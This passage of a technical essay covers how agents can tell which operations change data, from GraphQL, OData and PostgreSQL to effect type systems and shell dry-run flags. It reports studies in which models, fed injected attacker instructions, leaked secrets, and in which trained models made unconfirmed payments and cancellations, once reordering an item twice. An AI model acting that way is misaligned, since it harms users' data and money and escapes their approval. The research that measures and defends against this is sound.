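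The definition also has a gap. Meyer defines an abstract side effect as a concrete one that can change the result of a query. Read literally, this would let a query email a customer, as long as no other query reported the email. He can't have intended that, because he counts printing a page or sending a message as a side effect even if no object in the program changes. Effects outside the program are often what matter most for an agent.

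### Pop, next and messages marked as seen

Many familiar operations return a value and change state in the same call. A *stack*, for example, is a pile of items, and the operation that removes and returns the top one is usually called `pop`. An *iterator* steps through a collection, and in Java its `next` method returns an item and moves on. The table shows how to split such operations.

| Combined operation | Query | Command |
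|---|---|---|
| Pop an item off a stack | Read the top item | Remove the top item |
| Get the next item from an iterator | Read the current item | Advance by one |
| Open a message and mark it as seen | Read the message | Mark it as seen |

Meyer splits the stack operation this way and wants every object-oriented developer to follow the rule without exception. Fowler would also prefer separate operations for the iterator, but he finds pop so useful that he is "prepared to break it to get my pop". Seemann (2014), in *cqs versus server generated ids*, doesn't recommend the rule for all code either, because the resulting design can be complex and harder to use.

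These exceptions do little harm among programmers, who all know what pop does. An agent has more trouble with an unfamiliar operation called getNextTask on a shared work queue. If the operation also removes the task it returns, an agent that calls it only to look at the queue takes a task meant for someone else. C2 Wiki's *Command Query Separation* suggests that an accurate name for such an operation would contain the word "and", as in removeAndReturnLastElement.

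Marking a message as seen when it is opened is a clearer violation of command-query separation than of HTTP's rule, which doesn't quite forbid it. If a mailbox can report how many messages are unread, opening one changes that count. If reading and marking were separate operations, a mail program could mark a message as seen once a person has it on the screen, and an agent sorting the mailbox could read every message without marking any.

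Sometimes the owner of a system wants reading to have an effect. *How can you adhere to Command Query Separation if your Domain Model requires Queries to have side-effects?* (Seemann, 2015) discusses an exam website that keeps a score and offers hints. One of Seemann's designs has a command, UnlockHint, and a query, Read, which fails if the hint is still locked. The student still has to unlock a hint to read it, but it is obvious which call has the effect.

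### The gap between checking and acting

Splitting an operation into a query and a command leaves a gap between the two calls. Suppose an agent checks whether a reminder has been sent for invoice 17, finds that none has, and sends one. If a colleague sends a reminder in between, the customer gets two. C2 Wiki objects that the rule works badly in concurrent systems, where several processes use the same data, because a query followed by a command isn't *atomic*, meaning that other processes can act between the two. Callers would have to guard against this themselves, which is error-prone.

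Meyer replies that the objection confuses two problems. A program that needs to remove two consecutive items from a queue also has to keep others out between the calls, even though neither call returns anything. Programs need a way to reserve an object across calls anyway, and they can use the same mechanism for a query followed by a command.

This works well within one program, but an agent calling a web service can rarely reserve an invoice. A service that allowed it would have to make everyone else wait while the model decided what to do. HTTP's conditional requests are a better remedy, and OData, a standard for reading and changing data over the web, supports them. In an example from OASIS, which publishes OData, a client creates an order only if nobody has changed the customer's record in the meantime.

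Another remedy is a single operation that sends a reminder unless one has already gone out, and returns what it did. This breaks the strict rule that commands return nothing, but an agent loses little by that, because it needs the other half of the rule, that queries change nothing. Fowler points out that under the strict rule, an operation's return type shows whether it is a command or a query. Web services can hardly use that signal, because nearly every call returns something, so they need an explicit label.

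### Queries and mutations in GraphQL

GraphQL, a language in which a client lists exactly the data it wants from a service, has such a label. Its specification defines a *query* as "a read-only fetch" and a *mutation* as "a write followed by a fetch". A third kind of operation, the subscription, delivers data as events occur. The current edition dates from September 2025 (Byron, 2025, *Announcing the September 2025 Edition of the GraphQL Specification*).

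A request lists *fields*, and the service runs a function called a resolver to produce each one. Resolving any field other than a top-level field of a mutation "must always be side effect-free and idempotent". The service can therefore resolve the fields of a query in any order, or all at once, but it must run the top-level fields of a mutation one after another. If a query field changed data, the change might happen before or after the service read the other fields.

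However, nothing checks the resolvers. GraphQL's *Mutations*, part of the official guide, acknowledges that any of them could technically write data, and compares this to the convention against changing data on a GET request. GraphQL software does check that a request labelled as a query uses only fields available to queries. But if developers group their mutation fields under a separate type, this check may not stop queries from using them, because, as Eldredge warns, nothing guarantees that a query can't reach that type.

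An agent should read the label rather than the HTTP method, because clients often send GraphQL queries by POST. It can trust GET a little more here than elsewhere, since GraphQL's *Serving over HTTP* allows GET only for queries. A document can contain several operations, and a separate parameter selects the one to run, so a filter that checks only the first word might find "query" and let through a request that runs a mutation further down.

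The label also doesn't show whether a change is reversible. If a mutation deletes two records and the second deletion fails, GraphQL has no built-in way to restore the first.

### Functions and actions in OData

OData divides operations into functions and actions. OASIS specifies that functions "MUST have no observable side effects" and that actions "MAY have side effects when invoked". Clients call functions with GET and actions with POST. Like GraphQL, OData keeps the rule that matters to an agent, that queries have no side effects, but drops the rule that commands return no data.

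A client can use a function inside a filter, for example to list all customers for whom a sales-region function returns "Western". The service may then run the function once for every customer, so a function that sent an email could send thousands in response to a single request. This is a strong practical reason to require that functions have no side effects, but the protocol can't examine a function's code. OASIS's *Separate Functions and Actions* records that OData's committee sharpened the distinction between functions and actions while drafting version 4.0, to clear up confusion between them.

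A request can change data even if its address contains a function. In another example from the standard, a client sends a POST request to MyShoppingCart()/Items. The function finds the shopping cart, and the rest of the request adds an item to it.

### SELECT in PostgreSQL

In SQL, the commands INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE openly change data, but a SELECT command can also do so by calling a function. A common example in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, is:

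```sql
SELECT nextval('invoice_numbers');
```

A *sequence* is a counter that the database uses to generate numbers. The function nextval advances the sequence and returns the new number, so running the command twice gives two different answers and uses up two invoice numbers. A *transaction* is a group of commands that the database applies together or not at all. If a program cancels a transaction, PostgreSQL undoes the changes to its tables but does not take back any number that nextval returned. If it did, other programs would have to wait for each transaction to finish before they could get a number.

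PostgreSQL also allows a deletion inside a command that ends in SELECT:

```sql
WITH gone AS (DELETE FROM invoices WHERE paid RETURNING *)
SELECT count(*) FROM gone;
```

This command returns a number, as a harmless count would, but it also deletes every paid invoice. To classify an SQL command, an agent therefore has to know everything the command contains and what its functions do.

PostgreSQL has a declaration for functions, called *volatility*, with three possible labels:

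- IMMUTABLE functions don't modify the database and always return the same result for the same inputs.
- STABLE functions don't modify the database either, but their results may differ from one command to the next.
- VOLATILE functions may do anything, including modifying the database.

VOLATILE is the default and also covers functions that return random numbers, so it is only weak evidence of a write. The other two labels are more informative, and an agent can look them up in the database's catalogue. The labels are mainly for speed, because the database can call a function less often if the function's label indicates that the result won't change.

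PostgreSQL only partly enforces the labels. It won't run an UPDATE command written directly inside a STABLE function in SQL or PostgreSQL's own procedural language, but it allows such a function to contain a SELECT command that calls a VOLATILE function. A developer could put the nextval command above in a function called current_invoice_number, label it STABLE, and get no error, even though each call would use up a number.

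A *read-only transaction* is much stronger, because the database checks what commands do rather than relying on their labels. After the command BEGIN READ ONLY, PostgreSQL refuses to change ordinary tables, even inside nested functions. It rejects both commands above, including nextval on any ordinary sequence, and would reject current_invoice_number too.

The guarantee covers only that database and that transaction. PostgreSQL still allows writes to temporary tables, which disappear at the end of the session. A function written in a language with network access could send an email, or open a second connection and write through it. If an agent writes its own SQL, it may be able to end the read-only transaction with COMMIT and start an ordinary one. A read-only login would still stop it from changing the tables, but the login should also lack permission to run functions with effects outside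 the database.

### How often names mislead

In ordinary program code, a method's name is often the only sign of whether it has side effects. Many programmers expect a method whose name starts with "get" to return a value and do nothing else. In *Linguistic antipatterns*, Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol (2015) measured how often this is wrong. They defined 17 kinds of mismatch between the name, documentation and behaviour of code, built a tool to detect them, and counted them in eleven releases of ten open-source Java and C++ projects, with about 130,000 methods.

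| Mismatch, without an explanation in the documentation | Frequency |
|---|---|
| A "get" method does more than return the matching stored value | 65 of 2,457 (2.65%) |
| An "is" method returns something other than true or false | 246 of 3,307 (7.4%) |
| A "set" method returns a value | 641 of 5,855 (10.9%) |

Only the first row comes close to measuring undeclared writes. In earlier checks, an average of 72% of the tool's reports were correct across all kinds of mismatch. If that rate holds for the "get" methods, about 47 of the 65 are real, or 1.9%. More than half of the 65 came from one project, the image-processing library OpenCV, and three of the eleven releases had none. As with GET requests that change data, an agent that finds one such method should suspect the rest of that project.

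However, the figure isn't a rate of side effects, because it includes harmless extra work and leaves out methods whose documentation mentions what else they do. It also covers only methods that match a stored value of the same name, which excludes methods like getNextTask, where an agent has more reason to worry. Hilton observes that Java developers habitually put "get" in front of all kinds of methods, so the prefix may be less reliable outside the methods counted.

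One of the study's examples, a method called isValid, clearly breaks Meyer's rule. It checks whether some data is still valid, but only if a set delay has passed since the last check. When the delay is over, the method restarts it and calls another object to do the check. If the result is "invalid", a second call moments later returns "valid", because the new delay is still running. Arnaoudova and colleagues had listed the method for a different fault, returning a number instead of true or false.

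A name can also suggest a side effect that the method doesn't have. A method called setBreadth appears to change an object's size, but it returns a new size and leaves the object unchanged. An agent that avoided every "set" method would avoid this one unnecessarily.

Developers don't seem to mind "get" methods that do extra work. Of the 30 people who judged code from projects they hadn't worked on, 36% called an example of this practice poor or very poor. That was the lowest share for any of the 17 mismatches, which averaged 69%. Many of these methods will probably keep their names, since most developers don't seem to object to them.

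The researchers also asked 14 developers about mismatches in their own projects. The most common explanation, given eight times out of 22, was that the name had been accurate until somebody changed the code. An agent that can read the code should therefore check the current version for writes, including in any functions the code calls, instead of relying on the name.

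## Programming languages that put effects in types

Checking a function for writes by hand is slow, because it means reading the function's code and the code of every function it calls. A compiler, which checks a program and translates it into a form a computer can run, can do this instead. In some programming languages, it works out each function's side effects and records them in the function's *type*, so a caller doesn't have to rely on the name.

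A type describes the values an expression can produce. The expression 2 + 3 has the type int, meaning a whole number. A function that squares whole numbers has the type int → int, because it takes a whole number and returns one. If a program passes a customer's name to this function, the compiler rejects the program before it runs. But in most languages, the type int → int doesn't show whether the function also sends an email.

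A *type-and-effect system* gives every expression both a type, for the value it may return, and an effect, for the side effects it may have. *Types and Effects* (Lucassen 1987), a doctoral thesis supervised by Gifford, proposed this, and *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford 1988) gave an early version. The aim was partly to make programs run faster, since a compiler that can identify which parts of a program change nothing can reorder them or arrange for them to run at the same time.

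### The rules and a small example

The basic statement in such a system is

e : τ ! ε

which means "expression e has type τ and effect ε". The effect is a set, such as {read, write}, and the empty set ∅ means no effect at all. Wadler and Thiemann, in *The marriage of effects and monads*, use nearly the same notation, and three of their rules do most of the work:

- **Sequence.** If e₁ has effect ε₁ and e₂ has effect ε₂, running e₁ and then e₂ has the effect ε₁ ∪ ε₂, the union of the two.
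- **Definition.** Defining a function has no effect, but its type records what will happen when somebody calls it. The type τ₁ –ε→ τ₂ belongs to a function that takes a τ₁, returns a τ₂ and has the effect ε when called.
- **Call.** The effect of a call is the union of three effects: working out which function to call, working out its input, and the ε on the function's arrow.

Suppose the invoicing program keeps its latest invoice number in a stored counter and has these two functions:

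```
nextNumber()    = let n = get counter in set counter (n + 1)
currentNumber() = nextNumber()
```

The first function increments the counter and returns the new value. The second appears to only answer a question, without changing anything. The compiler can infer the effects of both in six steps.

1. get counter : int ! {read}, because it reads a stored value.
2. set counter (n + 1) : int ! {write}. The program already has n at this point, so it doesn't read the counter again.
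3. By the sequence rule, the two together have the effect {read} ∪ {write} = {read, write}.
4. By the definition rule, nextNumber : –{read, write}→ int, where the empty brackets mean that the function takes no input.
5. By the call rule, nextNumber() : int ! ∅ ∪ ∅ ∪ {read, write}, which is int ! {read, write}.
6. That call is the whole body of currentNumber, so currentNumber : –{read, write}→ int as well.

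PostgreSQL accepts a function much like currentNumber even when its label rules out changes to the database. A type-and-effect checker would reject currentNumber if its author declared only {read}, because the call rule adds the write effect of a called function to the effects of every caller.

The compiler can usually infer a function's effects, so its type stays up to date when the code changes, unlike its name, which somebody has to remember to change. Leijen (2014) gives the example of a squaring function in Koka, a research language. Its type is int → total int, where "total" means that it has no side effects. If a programmer adds a line that prints the number, the inferred type becomes int → io int.

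### What an effect leaves open

An effect is an upper bound on what an expression may do. Suppose a function sends a reminder if an invoice is overdue and otherwise just returns the due date. The compiler can't determine which branch will run, so, as Lucassen explains, the function's effect has to combine the effects of both. An agent can therefore rely on a function not to write if its effect doesn't include "write", provided the checker covers everything the function does. When the effect does include "write", a particular call may still change nothing.

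Effects also don't show how many times an operation happens. Sending one reminder has the effect {send}, and sending two has the effect {send} ∪ {send}, which is again {send}. Lucassen nevertheless used effects to identify some idempotent expressions, which have the same result whether they run once or twice. An expression that only reads memory is idempotent, and so is one that only writes, such as a line that sets an invoice's status to "archived". One that reads and writes the same place, as nextNumber does, usually isn't. This reasoning works for memory, where a second write replaces the first, but not for sending emails.

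Lucassen also divided memory into *regions* so that effects could specify which part of memory they concern. If invoices are in one region and the access log is in another, a function that only writes to the log has the effect write(log), and an agent looking for changes to invoices can ignore that function. Two expressions can run in either order if neither writes to a region that the other reads or writes.

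Koka can leave changes to variables out of a function's type if nothing outside the call can observe them. Leijen describes a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers by repeatedly updating two variables. Koka infers that it is total because the variables exist only during the call. Meyer had doubted that compilers could distinguish changes that callers can observe from those they can't, but Koka does so in this simple case. The same inference wouldn't work for his example of cached results, which remain in memory after the call ends.

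### Haskell's IO and Koka's named effects

Haskell is the best-known language that separates code with side effects from code without them. A Haskell function of type `Int -> Int` can't ordinarily write to a file or send anything. `readFile` has the type `FilePath -> IO Text`, as Hackage's *File Text* shows. `IO`, short for input and output, means that `readFile` returns an action that produces text when the program runs it.

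The function `removeFile`, which deletes a file, has the type `FilePath -> IO ()`, with the same `IO` as `readFile`. Wadler and Thiemann point out that Haskell groups all effects of this kind together, so the type separates pure code from impure code but not reading from deleting. The empty brackets are a hint, since an action that returns nothing is presumably run for its effect. But a function that reads a file and then deletes it could have the same type as `readFile`.

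Koka divides effects more finely. The basic ones in Leijen's paper include *exn* for a function that may raise an error, *div* for one that may never finish, *ndet* for unpredictable results such as random numbers, and *read* and *write* for memory, but a single effect, *io*, covers all input and output. The current Koka library has a separate effect, *fsys*, for the file system, but its *std/os/file* module gives the same effects to the functions that read and write a text file.

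Flix, another research language, does separate them. Flix's *FileSystem* lists one effect for reading files and another for writing them.

| Language | Effect of reading a file | Effect of writing a file | Can a caller tell them apart by effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell | IO | IO | No |
| Koka | exn, fsys | exn, fsys | No |
| Flix | FileRead | FileWrite | Yes |

Flix gives deleting a file the same effect, FileWrite, as copying a file or creating a folder. An agent could tell from this effect that a function changes the disk, but not whether anyone could undo the change. Leijen hoped to add an effect for reversible operations to Koka. A compiler could pass such a label from function to function, but a person would have to decide which basic operations should have it, and the compiler couldn't account for later events that make a change irreversible.

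### Escape hatches, foreign code and the network

A compiler's guarantee holds only if every part of the program goes through the checker. Haskell's unsafePerformIO function runs an action and returns its result as if it came from pure code. A programmer could use it to write a function of type Int -> Int that deletes a file. The deletion might happen once, several times or not at all, because compilers merge, reorder and skip calls to functions they treat as pure.

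Such escape hatches have legitimate uses. For example, the checker may not be able to verify that a cache is harmless, so the programmer has to vouch for it. The programmer also has to vouch for code in other languages. When a Haskell program calls a C function, the programmer declares the function's type, and the compiler can't check the C code. If the programmer leaves out IO by mistake, the compiler will treat the function as pure.

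There seems to be no published measurement of how often Haskell programs use unsafePerformIO, or how often it hides a real side effect. An agent that has the source code can partly make up for this by searching for escape hatches, which have distinctive names, whereas nobody can search a website for GET requests that change data. The agent would also have to search the libraries that the program uses.

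The bigger practical limit is that an agent seldom encounters such types. *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects*, an older paper on effect systems for Scala, reports that only one effect system, Java's checked exceptions, had reached a widely used industrial language. Checked exceptions declare how a method may fail rather than what it may change. The paper attributes the low adoption of effect systems mainly to how much programmers had to write.

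Types are also lost when software calls a service over a network. Suppose the invoicing service is written in Haskell, and its function for calculating a balance is pure. The agent sends an HTTP request and gets text back, and neither contains the function's type. An OpenAPI description has no standard field for it either. A Haskell client needs IO for every request, whether it lists the invoices or deletes them. The service's developers could generate a read-only label from the types in their code. That would be better evidence than a label typed by hand, but the agent couldn't tell them apart.

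### Checking code that an agent writes

Types are more useful when the agent writes code for a compiler to check. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which an agent writes short Scala 3 programs instead of calling tools one at a time. Each program runs only if it passes the compiler's checks.

TACIT is based on *capabilities*. A capability is a value, such as a file handle or a network connection, that permits some effect, and code that doesn't have the value can't cause the effect. Scala's type checker records which capabilities a function holds. A function of type `String -> String` holds none and is therefore pure, while one of type `String ->{f} String` can use the file `f`.

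Suppose an agent needs to summarise a confidential contract without revealing it. TACIT wraps the contract's text in a container called Classified.

1. The agent can ask the container to apply a function to the text, but the function has to be pure.
2. The container wraps the function's result as well, so the agent never receives the plain text.
3. If the agent supplies a function that also writes to a file or sends a request, its type lists the capability it uses, and the compiler rejects the program before it runs.
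4. If the agent prints the container, the user sees the contents on a separate channel, and the agent sees only asterisks.

The agent's code must use Scala's *safe mode*, which bans ways around the compiler's checks, such as unchecked type conversions and inspection of the program while it runs. Library developers can still mark their own code, such as a cache, as safe without having it checked, but they are then responsible for making sure it is safe.

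Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents would leak secrets from a sample project. For each of two models, they ran 120 trials with an attacker's instructions hidden in the project's files, and 11 in which the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext. With the container, neither model leaked anything. Without it, the result depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two of the 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Eight of MiniMax's leaks came in the trials where the user asked for the secrets.

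The extra checking did little to hinder the models. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models solved between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points more tasks by writing Scala than by calling tools in the usual way. In a test of repairing real software, MiniMax did slightly worse with Scala, scoring 41.7% instead of 43.3%. At most 8% of the customer-service programs had to be retried because the compiler rejected them.

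These results concern secrecy, and they carry over only partly to deletions and duplicate payments. If an agent isn't given the capability for certain files, the compiler will stop every attempt to touch them. But in the paper's examples, the capability for a folder allows both reading and writing. The airline test included one function that searches for flights and another that cancels a reservation. Their printed signatures list only inputs and results, so a reader would have to tell from the names which one changes the airline's records. Odersky and colleagues also don't try to prevent ordinary mistakes, so an agent allowed to cancel reservations can still cancel the wrong one.

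The guarantee does not cover other programs that the agent starts. TACIT can restrict an agent to a list of approved commands, but the compiler has no information about their effects. Odersky and colleagues therefore recommend approving only specific commands, such as a Git command that shows differences between files.

In *LACUNA* (2026), an agent fills a gap in an existing program, and its code can use only the capabilities available at that place. The compiler also rejects code that would keep a capability for later use. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which checks tool calls instead of code. The software around the model compares every proposed call with a set of permissions, each of which combines an effect type (read, write or exec) with a condition on the call's inputs. For instance, an agent might have permission to write only to files in one folder.

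CapScope's types distinguish reading a file from editing it, but every shell command counts as exec, whether it lists a folder or erases one. The safety of shell commands therefore depends on the condition, which has to analyse the text of the command.

### Effect labels for an agent's tools

Kovalenko and Redchych took effect types furthest for ordinary tool calls. Their simulated world, EffectWorld, has an office with 18 tools and a shop with 17. Each tool has one of four effects, and each effect comes with a rule for the agent.

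| Effect | Meaning | Office example | Shop example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Uses only its inputs | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Estimate a delivery | Don't call it for something already known |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | List emails | Search products | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event | Add to the cart | Read the current state first |
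| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email | Place an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

These four effects, unlike those in Haskell, Koka and Flix, distinguish changes by whether somebody can correct them. Kovalenko and Redchych could make this distinction because they designed the tools and decided the consequences themselves.

Each tool also has a separate flag for whether it is idempotent, and a *footprint* that lists what it reads and writes, much like Lucassen's regions. The tool that updates an event reads and writes only that event, while the tool that searches the calendar reads all events. Software can use footprints to determine whether anything has changed since the last search, and so whether to search again, or whether two calls can safely run at the same time.

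The declarations also let a program judge an agent's behaviour without a person or second model grading the run. After each task, the program replays the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the world and checks that the user confirmed every destructive call beforehand, that the agent never repeated a non-idempotent write, and that it read the relevant state before every write. The agent succeeds only if it also reached the goal, gave the user the required facts and changed nothing unrelated. However, the replay depends on the declarations being correct, so it would not reveal a mislabelled tool.

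### Careful in the office, careless in the shop

Kovalenko and Redchych trained small language models on examples of good behaviour in the office. They instructed the models in plain words to confirm anything irreversible, but normally didn't show them the effect labels. They then tested the models on similar office tasks, on harder ones with unfamiliar requests, and in the shop, whose tools had not appeared in training. The table gives the results for their main model, Qwen3-4B, when it could combine several calls in one turn.

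| Version of the model | Similar office tasks | Harder office tasks | Shop tasks | Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 shop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 51.7% | 74.4% | 7 |
| After training | 99.2% | 81.5% | 82.6% | 24 |
| After training with effect labels and some renamed tools | 99.2% | 81.2% | 83.9% | 19 |

In the office, training worked very well. The original model made 94 unconfirmed deletions and other irreversible changes in 498 tasks, while the trained one almost always asked first. In the shop, the trained model solved more tasks but made more than three times as many unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds as the original. Purchases were the worst case, with trained versions paying without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved buying something. In one run, the model bought an item correctly, then ordered it twice more because the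 simulated user had complained about the wording of its answer.

Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to decide when to ask for confirmation by the names of particular tools. It had learned to ask before using the office's delete and send tools, and no tool in the shop had those names. To test this, they trained another version with each tool's effect and idempotence written into its description, in the style of MCP's annotations. They also renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples so that the model couldn't rely on names alone.

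The labels and new names helped only a little. Unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19, and the corresponding drop in violations per task was too small to rule out chance. The share of purchases that the model made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, so the labels or the new names probably had some effect. Their separate effects are unknown because both changes were made at once.

Names may not be the whole explanation, because training also made the model more likely to call tools in general. In a separate public test of 240 requests that none of the available functions could serve, the original model declined 213 and the trained one only 180. Another version, trained on extra examples of when to decline, did as well as the original model on such requests but made 64 unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop. A model that decides more firmly whether a tool fits may skip asking for confirmation.

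Three other small models showed the same rise. Each made one or two unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop before training, and they made 45, 6 and 39 afterwards. But the original versions solved at most 14% of the shop tasks, and one of them hardly called any tools, so their low counts are little evidence of how careful they were. Qwen3-4B is a fairer comparison because it could already solve most of the tasks before training.

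All four models have at most four billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most commercial agents, and larger ones may generalise better. The worlds are synthetic, with requests built from templates and a simulated user who approves every proposal, even one for the wrong item. The study also doesn't test the original model with the effect labels shown, so it doesn't show whether labels would help a model without this training.

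The software around a model could hold back every call labelled destructive until the user confirms it. In the shop, that would have caught all 24 of the trained model's unconfirmed calls, whatever the model had learned about names. With real tools, it would catch only the destructive calls that somebody had labelled correctly.

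## Command-line flags: dry runs, force and confirmation

The effect of a shell command depends heavily on its *flags*, the short codes that usually follow its name. In `rm -r invoices`, the command `rm` deletes, and the flag `-r` makes it delete a folder and everything in it. Without the flag, `rm` would not delete the folder. Both the agent and any software that checks its shell commands, such as CapScope, therefore have to interpret flags.

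Some flags let a caller preview a command's side effects, confirm each change before it is made, or skip confirmation. These flags work only if the program's developer implemented them.

### What the standards fix

The Open Group (2013), which publishes the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, lists 14 guidelines for command syntax, which mostly govern form. A flag should be a single letter or digit after a hyphen, several flags may share one hyphen, and a double hyphen marks the end of the flags. POSIX reserves -W for vendors' own options but gives no other letter a general meaning. The guidelines bind only the standard programs that claim to follow them. The Open Group recommends them for all other programs, and in an earlier edition it gave "the chaos of historical UNIX system command syntax" as the reason.

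The GNU project, which writes free versions of the standard Unix programs, added long flags such as --verbose. GNU's *Standards for Command Line Interfaces* says one advantage of long names is that they can be consistent from program to program. GNU also expects every program to support --help, so an agent can often look up an unfamiliar flag before using it.

The way a command is written can change what it does. Suppose an agent runs `rm *` to delete the files in a folder, and one of them is named "-r". The shell replaces the asterisk with the name of every item in the folder, so rm treats "-r" as a flag and deletes the subfolders too. The double hyphen in `rm -- *` prevents this.

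### What the letters usually mean

The letters' meanings come from custom. Eric Raymond's *The Art of Unix Programming* (2003) calls this custom "a loose sort of semantic standard" in its section on *Command-Line Options*, and lists two or more common meanings for many letters. Some of these meanings differ widely. For example, -k usually means "keep" but occasionally "kill", and -d usually means "debug" but occasionally "delete".

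| Flag | Meaning related to side effects | Other meanings |
|---|---|---|
| -n | Dry run, in make, rsync, git add and git push | Number of lines in head, numeric order in sort, "skip the hooks" in git commit |
| -f | Force, in rm, cp, mv and git push | Name of the archive in tar, "keep following the file" in tail |
| -i | Ask first, in rm, cp and mv | Edit the file in place in sed, ignore upper and lower case in grep |
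| -r | Include subfolders, in rm and cp | Reverse the order in ls and sort |
| -y | Answer yes to questions, in apt-get and fsck | Show two files side by side in diff |

The flag -i makes rm prompt for confirmation before deleting, but it makes sed overwrite a file. Similarly, an agent that ran git commit -n expecting a preview would create a real commit and skip the hooks, scripts that might have stopped a faulty one.

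A dry run isn't a common meaning of -n. GNU's *Table of Long Options* lists -n for about a dozen programs, and it requests a dry run only in make. The table lists -y for two programs, and it doesn't mean "yes" in either. The Linux Documentation Project's *Standard Command-Line Options* warns that assuming a flag has its standard meaning is dangerous and advises readers to check the manual.

A long flag is much better evidence. Developers are very unlikely to use --dry-run for anything but some kind of preview, and git commit accepts it with that meaning. The long flag also tends to fail more safely. A program that doesn't support --dry-run will usually report an error and stop, whereas it may well accept -n and do something else. However, a simple script may ignore its arguments. If a company's script for archiving invoices did so, running it with --dry-run would still archive them.

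The flag for a dry run has different names in different programs. Make accepts `--dry-run`, `--just-print` and `--recon`, while the automation tool Ansible uses `--check`. Programs that read flags with GNU's software also accept unambiguous abbreviations, according to GNU's *Argument Syntax*. A filter that looked for exactly `--recursive` would therefore miss the equivalent `rm --recurs`.

### Reading commands that write

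Like a method's name in program code, a command's name can mislead. The command `sed 's/draft/final/' invoice.txt` prints the file with "draft" changed to "final" and leaves the file itself alone. With -i added, sed overwrites the file. The command find normally lists files, but it can also delete them:

```
find invoices -name '*.tmp' -delete
find invoices -delete -name '*.tmp'
```

The first line deletes the temporary files in the invoices folder. The second deletes the whole folder, because find reads its arguments from left to right and reaches -delete before checking any names. POSIX recommends that the order of flags shouldn't matter, but find treats these words as parts of an expression rather than as flags.

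Even a command without any flags can destroy data. For example, `sort invoices.txt > invoices.txt` leaves the file empty instead of sorted. The ">" sends the output to the file, and the shell clears that file before sort starts to read it. A rule that lets an agent run sort, sed and find because they "only read" would permit such losses, so the rule has to cover the complete command line.

### Force and confirmation when nobody is at the keyboard

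Flags such as -i are designed for a person who can answer a confirmation prompt. An agent's command often runs with no person present, so the prompt may stall the task or count as a "no". The agent then has a practical reason to add -y or -f, even if the prompt was the only safeguard.

Flags that force an action or skip confirmation remove different amounts of protection. In rm, -f turns off confirmation prompts and error messages about missing files. In git push, it lets the caller replace the history on the server, which can remove a colleague's work. The milder --force-with-lease replaces the history only if the server's copy is still the one the caller last saw, like a conditional request in HTTP. In apt-get, which installs software on some Linux systems, -y answers yes to ordinary prompts but still stops before removing an essential package. An agent should therefore check which protections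 a flag removes before using it.

If a command's --help mentions --dry-run, --force or --yes, running the command without that flag probably changes something, since a command that only lists files doesn't need a dry run. The lack of a dry-run flag is poor evidence of safety, because GNU's rm deletes files and doesn't have one.

### What happens during a dry run

Developers use "dry run" for anything from printing a command to a nearly complete rehearsal. The table includes commands for Amazon's rented servers (aws ec2), Terraform (which sets up servers and databases from written descriptions) and Kubernetes (which runs software across many machines).

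| Command | What it does | What may still change |
|---|---|---|
| `make -n` | Prints the commands it would run | Whatever certain lines change, since make runs them anyway |
| `git push --dry-run` | Does everything except send the updates | Whatever the pre-push hook changes |
| `aws ec2` with `--dry-run` | Checks the caller's permission | Hardly anything |
| `terraform plan` | Compares the description with what exists and lists the differences | Whatever programs named in the description change |
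| `kubectl apply --dry-run=client` | Prints the object it would send to Kubernetes | Hardly anything |
| `kubectl apply --dry-run=server` | Has the server do everything except store the result | Whatever a wrongly labelled extension changes |

A dry run with few possible side effects may also reveal little. Amazon's dry run shows whether the caller has permission to delete a server, but not what else would stop working. It also reports success as an error called DryRunOperation, which an agent could mistake for a failure.

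The exceptions in make follow from how people use it. Developers use make to build programs from a file of instructions, the makefile. Large projects often have several makefiles, with one starting make again for another. To show what the inner make would do, the outer one has to start it, so make runs any line that contains `$(MAKE)` even during a dry run. It also runs lines that begin with a plus sign and any instructions needed to update included makefiles, according to GNU. Consider this makefile:

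```make
tidy:
	rm -f drafts.txt
	+rm -f old-invoices.txt
	rm -f build.log && $(MAKE) report
```

`make -n tidy` only prints the first command, so the drafts survive. But it deletes the old invoices because of the plus sign, and it deletes the log because the exception covers the whole line, not only the part that starts make again.

This surprised an OpenJDK developer, who reported in *JDK 8015647* that `make -n all` "starts building stuff", although according to the help text make would only print commands. An agent can search a makefile for plus signs and `$(MAKE)` before relying on `-n`, but it would also have to search any included files.

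Terraform separates the preview from the change more clearly by using two commands, `terraform plan` and `terraform apply`. A plan still runs code, since Terraform has to query each service to find out what exists. A configuration can also include an "external" data source, a program that supplies a value. The program is supposed to have no side effects, but Terraform doesn't check this, so a program that sends an email would send one with every plan.

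Conditions can also change between the preview and the real run. Terraform can save a plan and later carry out that exact plan, and it rejects the plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed in the meantime. It may not detect a change that somebody made by hand in another program.

### How Kubernetes makes extensions declare their side effects

Kubernetes has the most thorough dry run of these tools. Its central program, the API server, receives requests to create, change or delete *objects*, such as a running copy of the invoicing service. Before storing a change, the API server passes the request through *admission controllers*, which can reject or modify the request. A company can add its own controllers as *admission webhooks*, separate programs that the API server calls over the network. For instance, a webhook might record every new service in the company's inventory, and a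 dry run that triggered it would leave a false entry.

Kubernetes' built-in controllers posed a similar problem. *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for dry runs, names four kinds that could have side effects. One enforces quotas and deducts each request from a team's remaining quota, so dry runs could have used it up. Developers had to check all the built-in controllers and change those with side effects, but they couldn't do this for webhooks that other companies had written.

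Kubernetes requires each admission webhook to declare its side effects in a field called `sideEffects`, according to *Dynamic Admission Control*. The value `None` means that calling the webhook has no side effects. `NoneOnDryRun` means that calling it may have some, but that the webhook suppresses them during a dry run.

1. The client adds `?dryRun=All` to a POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE request.
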